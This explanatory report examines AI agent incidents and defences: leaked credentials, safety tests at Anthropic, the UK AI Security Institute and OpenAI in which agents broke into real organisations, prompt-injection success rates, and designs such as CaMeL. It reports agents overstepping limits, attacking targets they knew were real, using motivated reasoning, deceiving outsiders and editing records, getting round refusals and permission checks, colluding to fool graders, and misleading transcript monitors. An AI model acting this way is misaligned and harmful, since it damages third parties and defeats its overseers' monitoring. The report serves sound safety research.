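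In a November 2026 case, a coding assistant doing a routine code review could not find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to programs and that often include passwords. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the assistant exposed live passwords and access tokens for a human-resources system and repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. The assistant had permission to read far more than the review required, and no filter removed the secrets before they entered its context. Udinmwen writes that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, which would explain the repetition.

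A password can leave the computer as soon as an agent reads it, because the agent normally sends its context to the servers of the company that runs the model. A post on the blog eve.gd (2026) describes how Claude Code read a file of secrets even though the developer had told it not to in written instructions. As in the Replit case, the developer relied on an instruction when he needed a technical restriction.

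Udinmwen's headline says that the assistant "confessed", but a model's account of its own actions is weak evidence of what happened because it can be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, was wrong about restoring the data. A log of which files the assistant opened is better evidence.

Even a safety check can leak data. Claude Code can ask the user to approve a command, and if the user tells it not to ask again, it saves the command in a file, along with any password the command contains. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way across 1,994 public GitHub projects. The credentials leaked because the software around the model stored them and people published the files, not because the model made a bad decision.

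### Safety tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can hack. In a common test called capture the flag, the tester invents a company, hides some text (the "flag") on one of its computers and tells the model to break in and find it. When a model in such a test attacks a real organisation, the label "agent fault" fits a little awkwardly, because the tester did order an attack, though not on that organisation.

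On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents across six runs. Four of those runs hit the same company. That is about one run in 23,500, but the runs searched include every one in which Claude might have got online, whether or not it did.

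The exercises came from Irregular, a firm that builds such tests. Anthropic told each model in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet. The prompt did not limit where the models could look for the flag, and the models ran without the filters that normally block hacking. Anthropic writes that checking the connection beforehand, or watching the runs live, would have helped reveal the mistake sooner.

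| Model | How it reached a real organisation | Effect | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company had the same name as a real one | Took credentials and entered a database with several hundred rows of live data; one run deleted a user's account | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious program in PyPI, the public library of Python software | 15 outside systems ran it; one exposed a security company's credentials, which Claude used to enter that company's database | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
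| Internal research model (one run) | Lost its assigned target and scanned about 9,000 others | Broke into a company's application, copied files and installed a remote-control program | Eventually recognised a real company and stopped |

Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable. The internal model looked for other targets because the test had automatically shut down the model's own after 24 hours.

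Mythos 5 went to the greatest lengths. It needed an account to publish its program, an email address to get the account and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to find money for a number, then found an email service that did not require one. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. PyPI removed the program within about an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new programs in isolation to inspect them, which would have limited the damage.

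Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Claude had used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, so an investigator who found traces would have had little reason to suspect an AI company's safety test. Anthropic's transcripts connected the intrusions to its models.

Anthropic later found that its search had missed some runs, including an incident from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for giving up did not work. It tried seven more times. It also broke into an outsider's computer, changed settings and read one person's private information. That brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of other tests and training runs and found no more cases of similar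 severity.

### Did the models know that the targets were real?

In July, Anthropic drew some hope from the fact that its newest model, an internal one, was the only one to stop. The company's later assessment undermines this. Anthropic "resampled" the incidents by restarting a model from a chosen point in the transcript to see what it would do next, often after editing the evidence it saw. The internal model, restarted from the point where it had stopped, backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. It may have been lucky the first time, or it might have stopped later in many of the replays, and Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

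Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet when it saw the evidence out of context. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its written reasoning at the time, the model had clearly reached that conclusion for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

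Changing the model's stated view did not necessarily change its behaviour. In replays of the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, as it had without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the computer was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

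Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so adding a record of the company's registration made no difference. It still interacted with the company's site in about two-thirds of replays. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23% of replays, in which the model mostly read pages harmlessly, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model had never checked whether it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, it answered in every replay that nobody had.

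Some of these failures would have been easy to prevent. When Anthropic told the internal model that it could give up without penalty if the test broke down, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. Reminders about permitted targets also worked on Mythos 5, but only briefly. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent that works for hours may therefore need software to enforce its limits.

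The replays have weaknesses. They began in the middle of a long run, so the model might have continued misbehaving only because its context was full of misbehaviour. Other language models graded most of the results. Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal states, and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive.

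The biased reasoning would also have misled Anthropic's monitoring. When the company tested one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterward, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor had treated the model's written claim that everything was simulated as true. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

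The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had a similar incident that July, but it had connected its agents to the internet on purpose to measure what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. Like Anthropic, it had switched off the filters against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they should not be counted as 19 separate incidents.

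That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent messages and files to real people, hoping that they or their coding assistants would run something malicious. One agent planted instructions for other AI systems to find, which is indirect prompt injection with an agent as the attacker. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

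AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour and has found no resulting harm, but in several cases this was only because a watchful person had prevented it.

The edited posts would have made an investigation harder for anyone outside AISI. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm that compared the summer's disclosures, points out that an agent can now help to create and alter the records that investigators later rely on. The firm recommends keeping logs that the agent cannot change. Reused accounts also complicate an investigation, because one account may contain the work of several agents, which an investigator could easily mistake for the work of one.

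AISI's design contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models trained to behave well.

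In August, AISI could not say whether or when the agents had understood that they were dealing with real people. Its findings up to then were mixed. It had less evidence than Anthropic because it saw only the provider's summaries of the models' reasoning.

### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test, and an alignment failure is one in which the model behaves in ways its developers did not want. Anthropic argued that the models had been given a false description of their situation and had acted reasonably on it, following the exercise's instructions to attack rather than pursuing a goal of their own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* similarly concluded that the models had stayed focused on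 their assigned tests, and Axios corrected the story to make clear that they had not "escaped".

Anthropic changed its position within weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, describes the incidents as a failure of operational security and as two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In the later assessment, Anthropic adds that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. AISI had meanwhile reported signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" in its own test, mostly from Mythos 5.

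In a different test, AISI found that an agent invented people and disguised what it had done. Anthropic says Claude never tried to hide evidence in the company's own four incidents, so the agent's conduct at AISI was worse in that respect. The model AISI tested was also responsible for the PyPI attack, and its behaviour at AISI makes it harder to explain that attack as an honest mistake about a simulation.

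The operational explanation accounts for how the models reached real companies, since none of Anthropic's four incidents would have happened on a closed network. It does not explain why one model published malicious code after noting that doing so would be wrong, or why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real. It explains even less at AISI, where the internet connection was deliberate. Differences between models under similar conditions also suggest that the models themselves were partly responsible. In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high because the program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. It also cautions that the models were correct when they said the simulation was fake.

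Anthropic suspects that training is part of the cause. Models practise on large numbers of automatically graded tasks, and they can score highly on badly built ones by cheating. When researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks, it broke out of simulated test environments and attacked simulated companies. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. However, the company could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

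Lowenstein Sandler, writing in early August before most of this analysis, thought it more useful to ask which safeguard had failed. OpenAI's models got out through a flaw in a network that was supposed to be closed, Anthropic's got out through a connection that nobody had checked, and AISI's agents used access that they had deliberately been given. The firm warns that each failure needs a different repair, and that anyone who treats the three as one problem will fix the wrong thing. This is sound advice for preventing a repeat, but it doesn't address how a model will behave when the next safeguard fails. The problem is unlikely to be confined to these three organisations, since the AI Incident Database lists an August 2026 report that a Meta model exploited a flaw in a real outside service during a test.

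Most of the evidence about Claude's conduct comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in finding that the cause was a misconfigured test, which can be repaired in days, rather than a flaw in the model it sells. Anthropic retracted its first explanation, which makes its later account more credible, but outsiders have seen only part of the evidence. It has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examine the transcripts and question its staff, who are allowed to share confidential information.

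## How often do attacks succeed, and what stops them?

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not how often. To measure that, testers run many attacks on an agent in a simulated mailbox, browser or software project and check whether each one achieved its goal, such as sending a private file to the attacker's address. The share that succeed is the attack success rate.

The result depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, then 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

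1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

An attacker can easily send 100 emails, so an agent that resists 99% of attacks may still be unsafe.

In practice, attempts are not independent. A model that has resisted one attack will probably resist similar ones, and some tasks may give the attacker no good way to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan got past the model 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% within ten and 99% within 100, so the formula is roughly right for ten attempts but much too pessimistic for 100.

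The success rate also depends on the task. VentureBeat reports February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 in which all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

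### Results for the leading models

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a system card (a report on a new model's abilities and safety) that included results from a Gray Swan benchmark. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. It builds the benchmark from attacks that worked on several models, then tries them on others. The attacks are meant to cause serious harm, such as stealing or destroying data or moving money.

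Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that 0.1% of single attack attempts succeeded and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Most successes came when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

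These figures are not exactly comparable. Anthropic's test used 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's used 1,810, and the two companies may have enabled different safeguards. The benchmark also changes over time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* put Claude Opus 5 at 2.0% within 15 attempts, but Anthropic's September card puts the same model at 4.8%. By then Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and begun counting answers from the older models that sometimes stand in for the newer ones.

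In OpenAI's own test, 3.77% of indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against Astra. At Astra's rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, well below the 8.5% in Gray Swan's test. One possible reason is that OpenAI tested Astra with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, after using the same approach to train the model.

*FrontierBreach*, by the security firm PromptArmor, tests some newer models on longer tasks. PromptArmor planted attacks in professional assignments from a benchmark called GDPval. The attacks are based on methods that its own threat-intelligence team discovered, and are meant to make the agent leak data, run ransomware or tamper with systems.

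PromptArmor works in AI security, so it has a commercial interest in high success rates. It also promotes FrontierBreach as having the highest success rates on leading models, so it was looking for attacks that work. The results show that these models can fail on realistic office tasks, but not how often an ordinary user's agent would fail.

| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach |
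|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 33.3% |

The ranking of the top models on FrontierBreach is uncertain. PromptArmor gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4.2 for Fable 5.2. Even these margins may be too small. Every published percentage corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 210 attempts, which suggests 42 cases run five times each. If so, Carbon's 2.4% is five successes, and all five could have come from one case.

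The differences further down the ranking are much larger than the margins. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of tests across the first 21 models and in 91.4% of tests on Grok 4.5, the worst performer. A company's choice of model can therefore change its risk considerably, even if nobody can say which of the top few models is safest.

### Attackers who adapt

Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that learns from how models respond. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it against newer ones on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks.

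The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, how many of the 40 scenarios Shade broke at least once. The filter is a program that checks tool output for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

| Model | Earlier Shade, no filter | Earlier Shade, with filter | Stronger Shade, no filter | Stronger Shade, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
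| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. In Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5 resisted 99.6% of single attempts. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and may not hold against a better attacker.

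Fable 5.1's poor figures are due to another safeguard, a filter that passes suspected hacking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in the stronger test went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on that model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter, which Anthropic added to prevent misuse, therefore made the agent easier to hijack. However, Fable 5.1 might have done worse on the requests it didn't answer, because the filter had probably removed those that looked most like hacking.

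Anthropic calls these test conditions deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and can't practise on it, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker can also send one email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent had a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the attack would succeed once on average. Because the same model may read many of those inboxes, most such emails would probably fail everywhere, while an occasional one would work on many people at once.

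### What each protection can guarantee

The main protections act at different points, so a designer can combine them.

| Protection | What it guarantees | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Nothing in any single case, only better odds | An unfamiliar attack works |
| Filtering what the model reads | Nothing in any single case, only better odds | Text that looks ordinary gets through |
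| Asking the user to confirm | No action on the list goes ahead without approval, if software enforces the pause | The user approves something harmful |
| Limiting permissions | The agent cannot do what its credentials do not allow | The agent misuses what they do allow |
| Keeping untrusted text out of planning (CaMeL) | Planted text cannot add actions to the plan | Planted text supplies false information |

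Training can't guarantee protection, because the model still has to distinguish instructions from data, but it has brought large improvements, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra show. It also doesn't take away any functions from the user, which is a good reason to prefer a well-trained model even if other protections are in place.

Filters work similarly. Anthropic's filter stopped about four-fifths of the attempts by the stronger version of Shade that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but Shade still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Filters are more useful if someone acts on their alarms, since an attacker who needs many attempts may set off several before succeeding.

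Anthropic's auto mode adds a second check, which blocks dangerous actions just before the agent takes them. It was tested in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 29 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven scenarios. No attack on either model succeeded with auto mode. The Decoder had earlier suggested that Opus 5 might have solved the problem for browsers, after attacks failed in all 129 scenarios of a previous test.

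The September attacks were written against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused without change. Defences tested only against fixed attacks have generally done worse against attackers who adapt. The zero result is therefore good evidence of protection against attacks of this kind, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone designed attacks to get past both checks.

A confirmation step lets a person notice, for example, that a payment is going to a stranger. It works best for rare, important actions that the software can describe clearly. Someone who has to approve dozens of steps a day may stop reading them. Confirmation also misses leaks that don't look like actions. In EchoLeak, data leaked when the user's program loaded an image, a step nobody would have thought to require approval for.

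Permission limits do not depend on anyone's judgement at the time. If an agent's credential only allows it to read a database, the database will reject a command to delete records, whatever led the agent to send it. But many tasks need the same permissions as an attack. A sales agent, for example, has to email strangers, so blocking those emails would prevent it from doing its job.

A limit is also only as reliable as the software that enforces it. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, and found rare cases in which the model got around broken permission checks. Very rarely, it also started other agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. An outside tester also found the model exploiting a flaw in an isolated test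 environment to read files outside it.

Combining protections helps only if they cover the same routes of attack. Chu sorted published attacks and defences by the part of the agent they concern and by how long an attack takes to take effect. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and three of those seven had documented attacks. Chu did the sorting alone. There may be fewer gaps in practice, because Chu did not try to list the defences companies use in their products.

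### CaMeL: planning without reading

Designers can also let an agent keep powerful tools but prevent untrusted text from determining which ones it uses. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed such a design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). CaMeL develops an idea Willison published in 2023, in which one model has the tools and another reads the untrusted text.

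Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of a meeting to the address in Anna's latest email. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds Anna's latest message, gets the address from it, fetches the minutes and sends them.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools, so the worst a planted instruction can do is make it return something false.
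3. Ordinary software runs the program. It attaches a record to each piece of data, showing where the data came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against rules that people wrote in advance. A rule might let the minutes go only to people who attended the meeting. If the address belongs to anyone else, the software stops or asks the user.

If the software works correctly, an instruction in Anna's email to delete files has no effect, however persuasive it is, because the model that wrote the program never received it. A false address is harder to deal with, and protection then depends on the rules in step 4. CaMeL also cannot stop a planted instruction from distorting a summary of the email.

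This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Choi and colleagues also used, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without it. The agent with CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. Some requests, such as "do whatever my manager's email asks", conflict with CaMeL's design because it is built to stop the agent from taking instructions from emails. Somebody also has to write the rules, which must be strict enough to stop data from leaking but not so strict that the user constantly has to approve actions.

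Later work has tried to make such designs more flexible. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft describe an agent that can revise its plan as results arrive. The software labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is, and can hide untrusted text from the planning model.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen before deciding on each click. Planted text has often worked well against them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) has the planning model write out the possible branches beforehand, such as what to do if a login box appears. The agent kept up to 57% of the leading models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. This is a much greater loss than on AgentDojo. An attacker could not add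 steps to the plan but could change the screen so that the agent took the wrong branch.

### Which protections also limit agent faults?

Limits on permissions protect against agent faults as well as attacks, because they apply regardless of why the agent acts. If the credentials of Replit's agent had not allowed it to delete a production database, it could not have deleted Lemkin's records, whether by mistake or because an attacker had hijacked it. CaMeL's rules can stop a confidential file from going to the wrong person, even if the planning model chose that person by mistake. But if the model misunderstands the request and plans to delete the wrong file, CaMeL will carry out the plan unless a rule forbids it.

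Training against prompt injection and filters for planted instructions do little here, since there is no hostile text to catch. A check on outgoing actions, like the one in auto mode, can help because it evaluates what the agent is about to do.

Asking the user to confirm actions can also help. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with no planted attacks, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files made mistakes likely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases. When the model was given a policy on when to ask the user, that rate fell to 8.0%, and unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%.

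Astra made far fewer mistakes to begin with, and the policy helped it less. Its overall mistake rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of leaking data stayed about the same (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). The policy is a set of instructions that relies on the model to detect a possible leak and ask the user, so it doesn't help when the model misses one. Software that pauses before every outgoing message would avoid this problem but interrupt the user more often.

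An agent's reaction to being stopped also matters, because many faults begin there. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model blocked a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, usually with a similar command, while Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning in the working environment, such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off other safeguards that might have stopped the agents. But a designer who relies on a warning that an agent can get around, rather than on a permission limit, still depends on the model's judgement.

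## How was the Hugging Face intrusion traced to OpenAI's models?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into real systems at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know which model the agent used or who had run it. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that the agents were its own, while investigating what seemed to be a separate problem.

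Attribution in a case like this involves four questions, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that answered it | Who held the evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an AI act? | A log of more than 17,000 actions | Hugging Face | Yes, from start to finish |
| Which model was it? | Records of OpenAI's test runs | OpenAI | Mostly an unreleased research model, with a smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol |
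| Who ran it? | Credentials, a server name and an outside account that both companies had come across | Both companies | OpenAI, in an internal test |
| Did anyone intend the result? | The agents' instructions and written reasoning, and what staff knew beforehand | OpenAI | There is no sign that any person did, but agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task |

### From the first warnings to the announcement

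The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet. On 8 July, some of them escaped the isolated test environment and reached the public internet. They guessed that Hugging Face held material about the test. They collected Hugging Face credentials exposed online and used them, along with flaws in the site's software, to get into its production systems.

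OpenAI's technical report says that the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports in its summary that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

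| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Left each other messages on an internal OpenAI service and got online without permission | An OpenAI team saw an agent doing this |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on duty advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the internal service | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and restarted its hacking tests |
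| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it out |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announced the attack and said it had told law enforcement |
| 17 July | – | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | – | The two companies connected their investigations |
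| 21 July | – | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

By 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious activity on their network to a particular test, so they knew which AI was acting and who was running it two weeks before Hugging Face needed this information. But OpenAI says that the leaders handling incidents did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages to each other, even after the service failed in July.

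OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for, so the comparison favors the monitoring.

### What Hugging Face could learn from its log

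Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". A detection program that uses a language model detected the attack. Hugging Face then used its own AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator handling attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers.

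The log showed thousands of actions over a weekend from many short-lived machines. That is strong evidence of automation but not necessarily of AI, because a conventional attack program can also run thousands of commands. The software was a better clue, as it appeared to be built on a harness for security research. The harness turned out to belong to a security test, but a criminal could have used the same kind of software, so it did not identify the owner.

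Identifying the model was harder still, because different models can write the same command. OpenAI was running its own models with reduced safeguards, but the two explanations Hugging Face considered were a jailbroken commercial model and an unrestricted model that anyone could download. The number of attackers was also hard to determine from the log. Hugging Face's later timeline refers to "the agent", but investigators who saw OpenAI's records counted about 700 agents.

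Hugging Face obtained this log partly by luck. The agents had taken over a machine hosted by another company and used it as a base. While shutting them out, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched them with its own. The reconstruction covers the about 17,600 actions the company could recover, so the full number may be higher.

Hugging Face did not give a motive on 16 July. By 27 July it was working with OpenAI, and its timeline of that date concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions. It presented this as an inference from the log, which recorded the files the agents looked for but not their reason for doing so.

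### How the two companies made the connection

OpenAI first communicated with Hugging Face about the attack as a possible victim itself. Two days later, OpenAI started its own investigation after agents attacking its systems triggered an alert. That activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI at first saw no link between the two.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and told Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because its own investigators had found that the intruder had them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this sequence from OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference.

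The shared credentials alone did not prove the connection, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public places, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too. Hugging Face then reported that the name of an internal OpenAI server and the same outside storage account had also turned up in its investigation. With all three matches, a coincidence was very unlikely.

Hugging Face's own evidence therefore contained a clue to the owner. Neither company says when Hugging Face noticed the server name or how it interpreted the name. The name would have been ambiguous without OpenAI's help, because an intruder might also have been attacking OpenAI, or sending traffic through a server it had stolen access to. Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI about the name, but only OpenAI could check which programs had been using that server.

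On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attack as having no known operator. OpenAI (2026) published its first account the next day. For five days, the public had no way to rule out that a Chinese company's model was responsible, which Schneier remarks would have made the same attack an international crisis.

### Which models took part, and what were they after?

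The most detailed answer comes from an outside inquiry by two staff members of METR, which is also examining Anthropic's incidents, and the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

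Around 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and around 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could not rule out that other models made a small contribution. OpenAI's first announcement named GPT-5.6 Sol and called the other model "pre-release", which might suggest that OpenAI planned to release it. A week later, OpenAI said the other model was a prototype it had never intended to release.

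The inquiry also changed the account of the agents' motive. OpenAI's first announcement and Hugging Face's timeline both said the agents wanted the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most were more interested in how the test was graded. Many had impossible tasks and had already found a way to work out the expected answers. However, they believed a grader would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had reached improperly, so they wanted to learn how to fool it. In fact, OpenAI's grader did not read those records.

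The investigators had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 of the agents as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. It judged that the main interest was the grader for about 60% of the agents and solutions or attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The two motives also overlap, since an agent might have wanted to see another's attempt because it showed how the grader had responded.

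OpenAI has evidence about the agents' motive that does not depend on the agents' own accounts. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This fits the view that agents began looking for ways to cheat when they could not solve a task.

### Did anyone intend the intrusion?

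No published evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. Under their instructions, the agents had to use one specified flaw in an assigned program and would fail if they used another approach. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI.

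A company can still be at fault for harm it did not intend. OpenAI's staff had seen agents get online without permission and had let a test continue after an alert. Schneier asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the case with the Morris worm, a student's experimental program that spread across the internet in 1988. A court upheld the student's conviction because he had meant to get into other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. By that reasoning, prosecutors would have to show that somebody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter outside systems, but the published records suggest carelessness instead.

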